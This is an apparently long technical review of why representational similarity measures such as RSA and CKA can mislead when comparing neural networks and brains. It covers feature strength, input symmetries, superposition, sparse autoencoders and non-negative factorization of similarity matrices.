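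To include this variance, the researchers measured the variance explained by all 16 possible patterns of the four relevant bits, rather than only by whether their sum was odd. A large gap between the features remained until they also trained on the hard feature first. The gap then disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one. Learning order and the variety of possible methods therefore seem to explain most of the imbalance in these small networks. This correction can't be used on a real model, though, because it requires knowing in advance which inputs each feature depends on.

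A feature present in 10% of the data also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, even though the networks learned both perfectly. Part of this difference may come from frequency alone. If two features move the activations by the same distance when present, the variance of each is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often it occurs. This is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one.

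In transformers, how strongly a feature was represented also depended on its position in the output sequence and on how many values it could take. Near the output, a noun's identity explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

These patterns do not reliably predict which feature will dominate. In an experiment with coloured, textured shapes, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, since it was the easiest feature to learn. ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they also learned colour first. When the images contained three objects and the labels were simpler, ResNets also favoured colour and texture over shape. In small networks, combining dropout (switching off random units during training) with the Adam training algorithm could give the hard feature a slight advantage.

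### Networks that look alike for the wrong reason

Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare many networks, each of which had learned two features of varying difficulty. By this measure, two networks that each computed two sums modulo 2 were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only simple linear features. If RSA tracked what the networks compute, the order of scores would have been very different, with pairs that had the same two features highest and pairs with one in common next. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

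Hermann and Lampinen had found smaller differences of this kind in image networks. The average RSA score was 0.62 for two networks trained to recognize shape and 0.41 for two trained on the harder task of recognizing texture. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62. From the scores alone, a researcher might conclude that the texture networks had learned different tasks from each other.

This matters because neuroscientists often use the similarity between individuals as a ceiling when they compare models with brains. If one person's brain activity predicts only 40% of the variance in another's, they may treat a model that also predicts 40% as about as good as it could be. But some of the unexplained variance could come from hard features that the two people compute in different ways. *Representation biases* describes an artificial network trained on several easy tasks that matched networks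 trained on several hard tasks better than those networks matched one another, though it could not do the hard tasks at all. Nobody has shown that brains have the same imbalance, and brains learn under other constraints, such as the need to save energy.

RSA may also fail to detect a weak feature that two systems share. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) tested this with SPoSE, a set of dimensions that describe how people judge the similarity of objects. The dimensions with the most variance were broad categories such as "animal-related" and "food-related", while those with the least included "fluffy/soft" and "orange". RSA was much less likely to detect a low-variance dimension when the researchers compared that dimension with the full similarity matrix. Separating the dimensions first kept the detection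 rate high.

A measure that ignored variance would avoid the problem in the colour and shape example. The definition in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* treats strengths of 3 and 1 as equivalent to strengths of 1 and 3, because each layer can be computed exactly from the other. But such a measure would also give full weight to noise. *Representation biases* points out that a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer, so the others don't affect its behaviour. Measures that ignore variance therefore need another way to identify the useful dimensions.

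### Inputs with a symmetry

Inputs can often be transformed without changing how often they occur or what the network must compute from them. For example, if edges occur equally often at every orientation, there is no reason for a network to treat 0 degrees differently from other angles. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that networks can respond to such a symmetry in equivalent ways that produce different similarity matrices.

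In their smallest example, each input x is a point on a circle of radius 1. Four units have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Unit i computes ReLU(w_i · x), where w_i is a vector of length 1 in the unit's preferred direction. Its activation is therefore the cosine of the angle between the input and that direction, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees. The table gives the activations for two positions of the units.

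| Input | Units at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Units at 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

In the first position, each input activates one unit, and the inner product of neighbouring inputs is 0. In the second, neighbours share an active unit, and their inner product is 0.5. If all the units turn by an angle φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the inner product is sin φ cos φ, which rises from 0 to 0.5 at 45 degrees and falls back to 0 at 90. Linear CKA between the two layers in the table is 0.82. RSA can't score them because every pair of inputs is the same distance apart in the first layer, and a correlation with a list of identical distances is undefined.

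A linear readout nevertheless recovers every point on the circle exactly, whatever the value of φ. The first and third units have opposite preferred directions, so h₁ − h₃ equals w₁ · x, and similarly h₂ − h₄ equals w₂ · x. The input is therefore

x = (h₁ − h₃) w₁ + (h₂ − h₄) w₂

The earlier result that rotating a layer leaves K unchanged applies to rotations after ReLU. Here the preferred directions turn before ReLU, so that result does not apply. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that K stays the same for all inputs only if the turn has the same effect as rotating the activations, and in this layer it does not.

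Rotating the units also provably leaves performance unchanged under certain conditions. Rotation must not change how often inputs occur. The correct answer must either stay the same when the input rotates or rotate with it, and the loss must treat all orientations alike. The readout may also have to adjust to the units' new orientation. The result still holds with noise if the noise depends on the input only through the activations.

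The task breaks the symmetry if some orientations matter more than others. A network that has to distinguish a 6 from a 9 can't treat all rotations of a digit alike. Turning its units could then change how well it performs, so a difference in K might reflect a difference in what the network can do.

The effect shrinks quickly as units are added. For n units with the same broad tuning, where n is a multiple of four, the cosine between two inputs varies by at most (2/n) tan(π/n). This is 0.5 for 4 units, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. However, the effect can remain large if each unit responds to a narrower range of inputs, or if training leaves a wide layer with few effective units. When the researchers trained networks with 15 units to reproduce their inputs, the units sometimes lined up in only four directions. In other runs, a penalty on total activation silenced all but four units.

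They then trained 1,000 small autoencoders to reproduce 180 rotated versions of a single handwritten character. Among those with 15 active units, the similarity between two images 25 degrees apart correlated with the position of the units (0.76), but reconstruction error did not (0.03). The further apart two networks' unit positions were, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91).

Standard image models such as ResNet-18 and DINOv2 also had similarity matrices that changed with the starting angle of a rotated image. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present this only as an illustration, because these models learned to recognize objects in photographs, which are usually upright, so the models may depend on orientation. Nobody yet knows how often symmetry lowers similarity scores in practice. Correcting for this effect would require knowing which symmetries the inputs have.

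### Freedom left by the task

Even without a symmetry in the inputs, a network can often change its hidden layer and compensate in the next one. Rescaling a ReLU unit and adjusting its outgoing weights, which can lower CKA without changing the output, is one case. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the possibilities for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, which compute

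output = W₂W₁x

If Q is any invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. In the coloured shapes example, each input gives its colour and shape as 1 or −1, and the network outputs both. The first layer multiplies colour by a and shape by b, and the second divides them by a and b. Setting a = 3 and b = 1 gives the hidden layer with unequal strengths from the beginning of the section, and setting a = 1 and b = 3 reverses the strengths. The two networks have identical outputs for every input, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.22.

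The network has even more freedom in how it represents properties it doesn't use. If the network has to output only colour, the hidden layer can represent shape at any strength, as long as shape doesn't affect the second layer's output.

Braun and colleagues divide the networks that solve a task optimally into four types. The first includes all of them. The second includes only those whose overall function W₂W₁ is as small as possible, so they don't respond to directions absent from the training data. Neither requirement restricts the hidden layer much. In one demonstration, the researchers chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, although the task was to place the items in a hierarchy.

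The third type minimizes the total squared size of the hidden activations and the output weights, and the fourth minimizes the total squared size of the two weight matrices. For both, the training data determine the similarity matrix completely, so the hidden layers of two networks of the same type can differ only by a rotation or reflection. In the coloured-shape network, the squared weights add up to a² + 1/a² + b² + 1/b². This total is 11.1 when a = 3 and b = 1, and its minimum is 4, when a and b are both 1, so the fourth type must represent colour and shape equally strongly.

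In simulations, the researchers let the weights drift among solutions to the same task. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably when either network was of the first two types, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between networks of the last two types stayed constant. But these two types usually have different similarity matrices, so a third-type and a fourth-type network can get an imperfect score even when they compute the same function. Similarly, in linear regression, how well one hidden layer predicted another depended more on the types of solution than on whether the functions matched.

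A low RSA score is therefore evidence of a different function only if something forces the networks towards a unique similarity matrix. According to Braun and colleagues, accuracy on new data and robustness to input noise don't do this, because both depend only on the overall function. Random noise in the weights does, because the networks that tolerate it best must be of the third type, and the task determines their similarity matrix. In the coloured-shape example, adding a small amount of independent noise to every weight increases the expected squared error about 2.8 times as much for a = 3 and b = 1 as for a = b = 1.

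The exact classification applies only to linear networks, but nonlinear networks also have some freedom to change their internal representations without changing their outputs. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, starting from small random weights. They then changed its activations for 1,024 images so that the activations, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label for any training image. They also made changes that preserved the output exactly, such as duplicating units or adding units that had no effect on the next layer. Most of these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original when the researchers added noise to the weights.

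*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to other networks with nonlinear functions. It separates the geometry into an essential part and an auxiliary part, and finds that the possible variation grows with the number of parameters beyond what the network's function requires. These results show which hidden layers are possible, but not how often training produces them.

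*Representation biases* describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in which a computer calculates directly on encrypted data. Decrypting the result of any step gives the same result as performing that step on unencrypted data, but the encrypted values are designed to be unreadable. A system could therefore compute with colour and shape even if neither had a recognizable direction or any visible effect on the similarity matrix. Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, which is one reason to expect learned representations to be simpler.

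### Whether variance is informative

A stronger feature is harder to disrupt, so a similarity score that depends on feature strength measures a real difference between networks. It may therefore be wrong to treat unequal strengths as a distortion. Suppose every hidden unit in the coloured-shape network receives random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the next layer reads each property from the sign of its unit. With strengths of 3 for colour and 1 for shape, it misreads colour about 0.1% of the time and shape about 16% of the time. Reversing the strengths reverses the error rates. The two networks produce identical outputs without noise but make different mistakes with it, and their low CKA reflects that difference.

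How strongly a network represents a feature also affects what it learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of a network that had already learned an easy feature and a hard one. The new label was equally related to both features, and when that relationship was strong, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. This result fits Harvey and colleagues' interpretation of CKA as the average agreement between readouts with limited weights, since a readout needs smaller weights to use a stronger feature. Two networks with the same outputs but different feature strengths could therefore generalize differently after further training.

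Learning order is harder to infer. Features that a network learns earlier tend to be represented more strongly, but so do common features and those with many possible values. The ResNets represented shape most strongly even though they learned colour first. The finished network alone isn't enough to tell which of these factors made a feature strong.

The defence of variance doesn't cover the symmetry case, because turning the units around the circle changes K without changing the network's robustness, at least on tasks that respect the symmetry and with noise that depends only on the activations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth accept that the difference may still interest someone who wants to know whether each input activates one unit or several. They call it a confound because it can change the result of an analysis, not because it is always an error.

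*Representation biases* acknowledges that unequal strengths reflect real differences between features and have consequences. It objects to inferring that a feature with little variance must be unimportant, and the experiments support it. Both features in the first network were equally important to its task, but one was ten times as strong as the other. A similarity score can provide information about robustness and ease of learning without showing which computations the networks share.

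The same problem complicates the evidence that separately trained networks converge. *Representation biases* raises the possibility that they agree mainly on the easiest features, which dominate every network's similarity matrix whether or not they matter most. Another possibility is that learning systems face common constraints that leave few good representations. Braun and colleagues' result on weight noise provides an example of such a constraint, and they suggest that training may favour small weights even without an explicit penalty. Removing the strongest shared features before comparing networks would help to distinguish these explanations, because little agreement should remain if it came mostly from easy features.

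## Different similarities when many features share few units

Two networks that represent the same features can also get a low similarity score if each represents more features than it has units. Some features must then have overlapping directions, and if the overlaps differ between the networks, the networks will represent different pairs of inputs as similar. Liu and colleagues calculated how much this lowers the standard scores and tested whether comparing the underlying features raises them again.

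### Three features in two units

Suppose the inputs vary in colour, shape and size. Each feature is either 1 or −1, and the test set contains all eight combinations. Networks C and D each have two units, so neither can give all three features perpendicular directions.

| Feature | Direction in C | Direction in D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Shape | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Size | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |

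Size overlaps with both other features in C, as shape does in D. An input with colour 1, shape −1 and size 1 has the activation vector (1.71, −0.29) in C and (0.29, 0.29) in D. All eight inputs have different vectors within each network, so a suitable decoder could recover the three features exactly from either network's activations. But the CKA between the networks is only 0.80.

### Similarity between tables of overlaps

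Liu and colleagues write an input's activation vector as y = Az. The vector z lists the values of n features, and each column of A is one feature's direction across the m units. If the rows of a table Z hold the feature values of N inputs, the table of activations is H = ZAᵀ, and the similarity matrix is

K = HHᵀ = ZAᵀAZᵀ = ZGZᵀ, where G = AᵀA

G contains the inner products of the feature directions, so it records how much each pair of features overlaps.

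The derivation assumes that the network encodes the features linearly and that the inputs are independent samples. It also assumes that the features are uncorrelated, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. With many inputs, ZᵀZ is then close to N times the identity matrix. Moving the last matrix in a product to the front doesn't change the trace, so

tr(K_a K_b) = tr(G_a ZᵀZ G_b ZᵀZ) ≈ N² tr(G_a G_b)

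The same step applies to the denominator of CKA, and the factors of N² cancel:

CKA ≈ tr(G_a G_b) / √(tr(G_a²) tr(G_b²))

This is the cosine between the two tables of overlaps. Liu and colleagues' version of RSA, which correlates inner products instead of distances, approaches the same value because the inner products between different inputs average zero.

Every feature in C and D has an inner product of 1 with itself. C also has overlaps of 0.71 between colour and size and between shape and size, while D has them between colour and shape and between shape and size. The products of matching entries add up to 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, and the squared entries of each table add up to 5, so the score is 4/5 = 0.80.

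The formula no longer contains the feature values, so two networks with the same thousand features could get a wide range of scores. If D's directions were a rotated copy of C's, the tables of overlaps would be identical and the score would be 1. Superposition therefore lowers the score only when the pattern of overlaps differs between the networks.

Linear regression has a similar problem. The best weights for predicting network b from network a, and the variance they explain, are approximately

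W = A_b A_aᵀ(A_a A_aᵀ)⁻¹

R² = 1 − ‖A_b − WA_a‖² / ‖A_b‖²

For C and D, R² is 0.72 in both directions. Regression can reverse any invertible mixing of the units, but each of these networks compresses three dimensions into two, and a linear map can't restore the missing dimension.

### Independent random directions

To predict a typical score, Liu and colleagues suppose that the two networks' directions are independent and random. Let every entry of A come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Then tr(G_a G_b) is the sum of the m² squared entries of A_b A_aᵀ, each with an expected value of n, so its expected value is m²n. For a network compared with itself, the expected value is mn(m + n + 1). The ratio gives

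expected CKA ≈ m / (m + n + 1)

The expected R² for regression is m/n, up to a maximum of 1. For two networks that share all of their 1,000 features:

| Units in each network | CKA | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

With 1,000 units, neither network needs superposition, and regression is perfect. But CKA is still only 0.50, because random directions overlap even when there is room for perpendicular ones. A low CKA is therefore not specific evidence of superposition.

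Liu and colleagues checked the predictions with 16,384 artificial inputs and 200 pairs of random matrices at each size, and all three measures closely matched the predictions. Such low scores would be hard to interpret with fewer inputs. With 100 units and only 1,000 inputs, for example, the chance level of ordinary CKA would be about 0.08, almost as high as the predicted score.

### Why sparse features survive compression

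The features can still be recovered if only a few are active on each input. If the features in network C can take any value, the activation vector (1.41, 1.41) could mean size at 2, or colour and shape at 1.41 each. If at most one feature is ever active, the vector must mean size at 2.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, generalizes this argument. Suppose two different vectors of feature values, each with at most k active features, produced the same activations. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and A would map it to zero. This can't happen if A approximately preserves the length of every such sparse vector, a condition called the restricted isometry property. Random matrices almost always satisfy it if m is at least a constant times k ln(n/k). For 10 active features out of 1,000, k ln(n/k) is about 46, so 100 units may well be enough.

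A matrix can preserve lengths this well and still give a CKA of 0.09 because most pairs of inputs have very little in common. With 1,000 uncorrelated features, the true cosine between two random inputs typically differs from zero by about 0.032. Compression into 100 units adds an error of about 0.1. This is small compared with the cosine of 1 between an input and itself, but about three times the true variation between pairs. If two networks have independent errors, their CKA is 0.032² / (0.032² + 0.1²), or about 0.09.

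Inputs that share most of their active features are less affected. If their true cosine is 0.8, an error of 0.1 will rarely stop them from being neighbours. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why Gröger and colleagues found that agreement about neighbours survived calibration better than CKA did.

Recovery usually requires a nonlinear decoder. In the example with 100 units, the best linear readouts explain only 10% of the features' variance on average, because active features interfere with the readouts of inactive ones. Shi and colleagues' survey distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear decoder recovers a feature to the required accuracy, from non-linear superposition, where only a more flexible decoder does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a quantitative gap between the two kinds of recovery. It also finds that, with reasonable sparsity, the number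 of features that later layers can easily read may still grow exponentially with the number of units.

### When partial overlap scores higher

Compression can even reverse the ranking of two comparisons. Suppose each network has l features and shares a fraction u of them with the other. With independent random directions, the expected CKA is about

u √(r_a r_b), where r = m / (m + l + 1)

Liu and colleagues simulated networks with 1,000 features each. When about 100 features are active on each input, k ln(l/k) is about 230. By this formula, a network with 691 units scores 0.28 against a 230-unit network with exactly the same features, but 0.29 against a 691-unit network that shares only 70% of its features. In the simulations, too, some partly overlapping pairs scored higher than fully overlapping pairs that were more compressed.

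Even so, CKA, RSA and regression correctly measure how similar two sets of activations are under linear comparisons, and Liu and colleagues don't conclude that these measures are flawed. This similarity matters to anyone who plans to read the activations with a linear decoder, but the measures are misleading as estimates of how many features two networks share.

### Comparing recovered features

The obvious remedy is to recover the features before comparing them. Liu and colleagues began with a case where they knew the features. They trained a matrix to compress 1,024 sparse features into fewer units, and an encoder that recovers the features by keeping only its 32 or 64 largest outputs. They call this pair a supervised SAE because its training uses the true feature values.

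They trained two of these systems from different random seeds. As the number of units fell, regression between the two sets of activations became less accurate. But the features recovered from one system predicted the other's activations almost perfectly until there were too few units for reliable recovery. This is almost guaranteed when recovery works, because the activations are a linear function of the features. The learned compressions also had different overlaps, which is more informative because it shows that the effect doesn't depend on choosing the directions at random.

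Ordinary SAEs, which see only the activations, recovered much of the lost similarity, though less than the supervised ones. Liu and colleagues gave them the true number of features and the true sparsity, and the features were all about equally common. In a real network, researchers don't know the number of features or their sparsity, and some features are much more common than others, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

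Ordinary SAEs also have a harder task than a compressed-sensing decoder, which knows A in advance. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the activations determine the dictionary. The features must occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the dictionary must offer the best trade-off between its size and the number of entries needed per input. Any other dictionary that meets the second condition must then use at least twice the true maximum number of features on some inputs. This is a theoretical reason to expect a unique answer, but it doesn't guarantee that SAE training will find it.

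### DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues then compared layers of pretrained image encoders from the DINO and CLIP families, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For 630 pairs of layers, they tested in both directions whether one layer's SAE latents predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. The latents did better in most cases. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that real networks represent similar features in different superposition arrangements.

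The wider code could explain part of the gain. Each SAE had twice as many latents as the layer had units, so the regression had twice as many predictors. Scoring on 10,000 held-out photographs guards against overfitting, but the latents are also nonlinear functions of the activations, so a linear regression on them can fit relationships that one on the activations can't. Suppose a unit in one network has a value x that is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and a unit in another network has the value |x|. Linear regression from x explains none of the variance in |x|. But a sparse code with two latents, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), predicts it perfectly because they add up to |x|. A researcher could describe this as two features sharing a unit or as one feature and a nonlinear function of it, and the score would improve equally in either case.

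A bigger concern is that Liu and colleagues trained the two SAEs together so that each layer's latents could reconstruct both layers' activations. They later scored the latents on nearly the same task, whereas they fitted only a linear regression to the raw activations. For these models, the paper describes no control with random latents or separately trained SAEs, so we can't infer how much superposition there is from the size of the gain.

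### Matching units and predicting brains

The earlier *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) used separately trained SAEs and included a random control. It focused on soft matching, which pairs the units of two networks to give the highest average correlation and can divide a unit's weight among several partners. This measure is especially sensitive to superposition. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and its best match mixes q uncorrelated features equally, their correlation is 1/√q, or 0.58 for three features. If one network's units combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best matches have a correlation of 0.5.

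Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently, and almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. Replacing the units with SAE latents sharply raised the soft-matching score for the 16- and 32-unit pairs but lowered it for the 8-unit pair, possibly because the 8-unit networks had learned fewer features in common.

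Longon and colleagues repeated the test on pairs of ResNet50 image classifiers and pairs of vision transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Latents matched across models better than units did in the deep layers of both architectures and in the transformers' intermediate layer, but worse in ResNet50's intermediate layer. They suggest that the simpler features in that layer may need less untangling, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits.

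Regression gave mixed results. One network's latents generally predicted the other network's units better than the first network's units did. But predicting latents from latents usually gave lower scores than predicting units from units, perhaps because errors from both SAEs accumulated. If SAEs simply revealed the true features, both scores should have risen.

Longon and colleagues also tested SAEs with random weights to control for the width and sparsity of the code, though they report the results only in charts. A random encoder is a fairly weak control because it has not been trained to preserve the information in the activations. The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues would be a stronger control. When probes could use five latents, SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder did only 3 to 8% worse than fully trained ones.

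Longon and colleagues also used latents to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. The scans covered higher visual areas in four people, who each saw 10,000 images three times. For the first person, latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer, and the other three showed similar patterns. This approach needs no SAE for the brain, since regression can mix the network's latents to fit each small region of the scan. But Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may construct new representations instead of separating existing ones. Other codes can also improve predictions. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) reports that a method based on visual prototypes predicted brain responses better than an SAE trained on activations from DINOv3, another image model.

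### CKA and neighbours on sparse codes

Another way to compare sparse codes is through their similarity matrices. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained a separate SAE on the activations of each of 24 image, text and multimodal models. They computed CKA for both the original activations and the sparse codes, but chose not to interpret the results for the codes because latents are nonnegative and mostly zero, which biases the geometry whatever the features are. Their study therefore can't settle whether SAEs restore the CKA that superposition removes.

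Bangachev and colleagues based their conclusions on neighbours instead. In samples of 1,000 captioned photographs, two models' sparse codes usually shared more of their ten nearest neighbours than their original activations did, especially when one model handled images and the other text. The score expected by chance doesn't depend on the number of latents, so width can't inflate it the way it inflates CKA. But when they counted the 100 nearest neighbours, a tenth of the sample, the sparse codes consistently agreed less than the original activations. They attribute this to the similarity between models being local, although the SAEs may also have discarded some of the broader structure.

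Part of the local gain might come from preprocessing. Centring the original activations also increased agreement for nearly every pair of models, and the SAEs subtract an offset initialised to the mean activation before encoding. Bangachev and colleagues also removed latents that were active on more than 10% of inputs. A comparison with centred activations and random sparse codes would help isolate the effect of the learned features.

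### How differently real networks arrange features

The theory predicts low scores on the assumption that networks arrange their features independently, but there is evidence against this. Liu and colleagues point out that some kinds of tuning recur across individuals and species, such as cells that detect edges and cells that respond to faces. Prominent features may therefore reliably get dedicated neurons. The privileged axes reported by Khosla and colleagues also suggest that arrangements are partly shared.

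Dedicated units raise CKA only if their features are strong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 equally strong features each have their own unit in both networks, and the other 980 share the remaining 80 units at random. The expected CKA is then about 0.08, slightly below the original 0.09, because the other features have fewer units to share. If the 20 features have ten times the variance of the rest, the expected CKA rises to about 0.20.

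*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that sufficiently hard tasks can push networks towards the same axes. If so, independent random directions are a poor model for the networks researchers most often compare. However, the paper shows that networks with well-matched axes can still get low RSA and CKA scores, because both measures are sensitive to the relative scale of features and to duplicate features.

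The theory also assumes that features are uncorrelated, but real features such as fur and ears often occur together. Liu and colleagues leave the size of the effect of these correlations to future work.

They also suggest that larger models score as more similar because they compress their features less. In line with this, Bangachev and colleagues found that the directions in SAE dictionaries were closer to perpendicular in wider models. But random directions also become closer to perpendicular as width increases, so this finding is weak evidence about how the models arrange their features.

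In their study of calibrated scores, Shi and colleagues reduced every model's activations to 128 principal components to give them the same width. Among BLOOMZ language models, the correlation between model size and CKA above chance stayed the same at the middle layer and fell only from 0.92 to 0.85 at the last layer. The number of coordinates compared therefore explains little of that correlation. The compression hypothesis remains open, because the models had already arranged their features in layers of different widths before the reduction.

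## Recovering features from similarities

A similarity matrix K determines a layer's activations only up to a rotation, so it doesn't single out any directions as the features. SAEs solve a similar problem by assuming that few features are active on each input. Researchers can make comparable assumptions about K alone and, in favourable cases, recover dimensions that people can name. They don't need the activations, so the same method works on similarities from a network, a brain recording or human judgements.

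### Why standard axes are hard to name

Carroll and Arabie (1980) distinguish two senses of multidimensional scaling. In the narrower sense, it represents inputs as points so that the distances between them match the measured dissimilarities. Rotating all the points together doesn't change these distances, so the axes are arbitrary.

Principal component analysis chooses its axes by variance. In the layer with a colour unit and a shape unit, both properties have the same variance, so any two perpendicular axes qualify. Adding a few more red circles and blue squares to the test set breaks the tie, but the first component then runs from blue squares to red circles and the second from blue circles to red squares, so each component mixes colour and shape.

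Sparsity alone leads to the same axes. The absolute activations of the four inputs sum to 8 on the colour and shape axes but only 5.66 on the axes rotated by 45 degrees, where each input has one zero coordinate.

### A case with one solution

Non-negativity gives a better answer here. Suppose K counts the properties that two inputs share:

| | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
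| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The aim is to write the similarity matrix K as WWᵀ, where W has one row per input, one column per dimension and no negative entries. Each entry of W is a loading, which measures how much a dimension applies to an input. To get the similarity of two inputs, we multiply their loadings on each dimension and add the products.

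With four dimensions there is only one solution, apart from the order of the columns. The red circle and the blue square have a similarity of 0. This similarity is a sum of products, none of which can be negative, so every product must be 0 and no dimension can apply to both inputs. The same is true of the red square and the blue circle. Any three inputs include one of these two pairs, so a dimension can apply to at most two inputs, which must share a property. Four pairs share a property, and each pair must have its own dimension to produce its similarity of 1. The dimensions must therefore be red, blue, circle and square.

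The diagonal then determines the loadings. If a dimension has loadings a and b on its two inputs, ab must be 1, and the dimension adds a² + b² to the trace. This sum is at least 2, with equality only when a and b are both 1. The trace of K is 8, so each of the four dimensions adds exactly 2, and every loading is 1.

Shaked-Monderer (2020), in *On the number of CP factorizations of a completely positive matrix*, proves a general result that includes this example. If no three inputs are all similar to one another and a chain of similar inputs connects every pair, the solution is unique exactly when reversing the signs of the matrix's off-diagonal entries gives a matrix with no inverse. In the example, every row of that matrix contains 2, −1, −1 and 0, which add up to zero, so it has no inverse. The result also rules out solutions with more than four dimensions, unless some dimensions are multiples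 of others.

Small changes can remove this uniqueness. Suppose each input also has a property of its own, which raises its similarity with itself to 3. Four dimensions can still reproduce K, but in two ways. In both, the dimensions correspond to red, blue, circle and square, and each has a loading of 1.62 for one of its two inputs and 0.62 for the other. A researcher could name the dimensions correctly but might wrongly conclude that the network represents one red input as much redder than the other.

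### A case with many solutions

Now suppose instead that all four inputs have a black outline, which adds 1 to every entry of the original table. K no longer contains any zeros. Five dimensions, one for the outline and one for each of the other properties, reproduce it exactly, but so do these three, apart from rounding:

| Input | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
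| Red circle | 1.61 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Red square | 1.03 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Blue circle | 0.61 | 1.61 | 0.24 |
| Blue square | 0.03 | 1.03 | 1.39 |

Someone might name these dimensions red, blue and square. Exchanging the roles of colour and shape gives an equally exact solution, with dimensions for circle, square and blue, and there are infinitely many others. Preferring fewer dimensions or smaller loadings would not recover the five properties, because the three-dimensional solution has fewer dimensions and its loadings add up to 9.8, compared with 12 for the five properties.

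Zeros aren't always necessary for a unique solution, since Shaked-Monderer gives a matrix for five inputs that has no zeros and only one solution. But overlapping dimensions often allow other solutions. If one dimension applies to every input that another applies to, as the outline applies to every red input, rotating the two slightly produces different non-negative loadings with the same K.

### From additive clustering to odd-one-out choices

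Psychologists worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In 1979 Roger Shepard and Phipps Arabie proposed additive clustering, which models the similarity of objects i and j as

s_ij = Σ w_k f_ik f_jk + c

Here f_ik is 1 if object i has feature k and 0 otherwise, w_k is the feature's weight, and c is a constant. Tenenbaum's *Learning the structure of similarity* describes this as a weighted sum of common features, so it resembles Tversky's contrast model without the terms for distinctive features. In the example, setting c to 1 would account for the black outline and restore the zeros.

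Because each object either has a feature or doesn't, fitting the model means searching through tables of which objects have which features. With four objects and four features, there are 65,536 such tables. For larger problems, *Constructing Distributed Representations Using Additive Clustering* uses a heuristic search, which isn't guaranteed to find the best answer.

Later researchers replaced these yes-or-no features with non-negative loadings and collected similarity judgements through a simpler task. Participants see pictures of three objects and choose the odd one out. As *How the mind sees the world* explains, they don't have to describe any dimension in words, which helps because a given description might not apply to every comparison. The model predicts that people will group objects i and j, leaving out k, with probability

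exp(x_i · x_j) / [exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k)]

where x_i is the list of object i's loadings. Fitting adjusts the loadings to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, while favouring zeros. With the red, blue, circle and square dimensions, for example, the model predicts that people shown a red circle, a red square and a blue square will pick the red circle 42% of the time, the blue square 42% and the red square 16%.

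*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* used this approach to derive sparse, non-negative dimensions for 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) developed it further in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*. They analysed 1.5 million judgements, about 0.14% of the billion or so possible triplets, according to Love and Roads (2021) in *Similarity as a Window on the Dimensions of Object Representation*. The Max Planck Society's *From fluffy to valuable* reports that 49 properties, such as "is animal-related" and "can move", were enough to describe all the objects.

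The number of dimensions can vary, though. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a later version with 66 dimensions, based on 4.7 million judgements of the same objects. The method also works for other kinds of image. *Core dimensions of human material perception* found 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive", in 1.8 million judgements of photographs of materials.

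### A network as a participant

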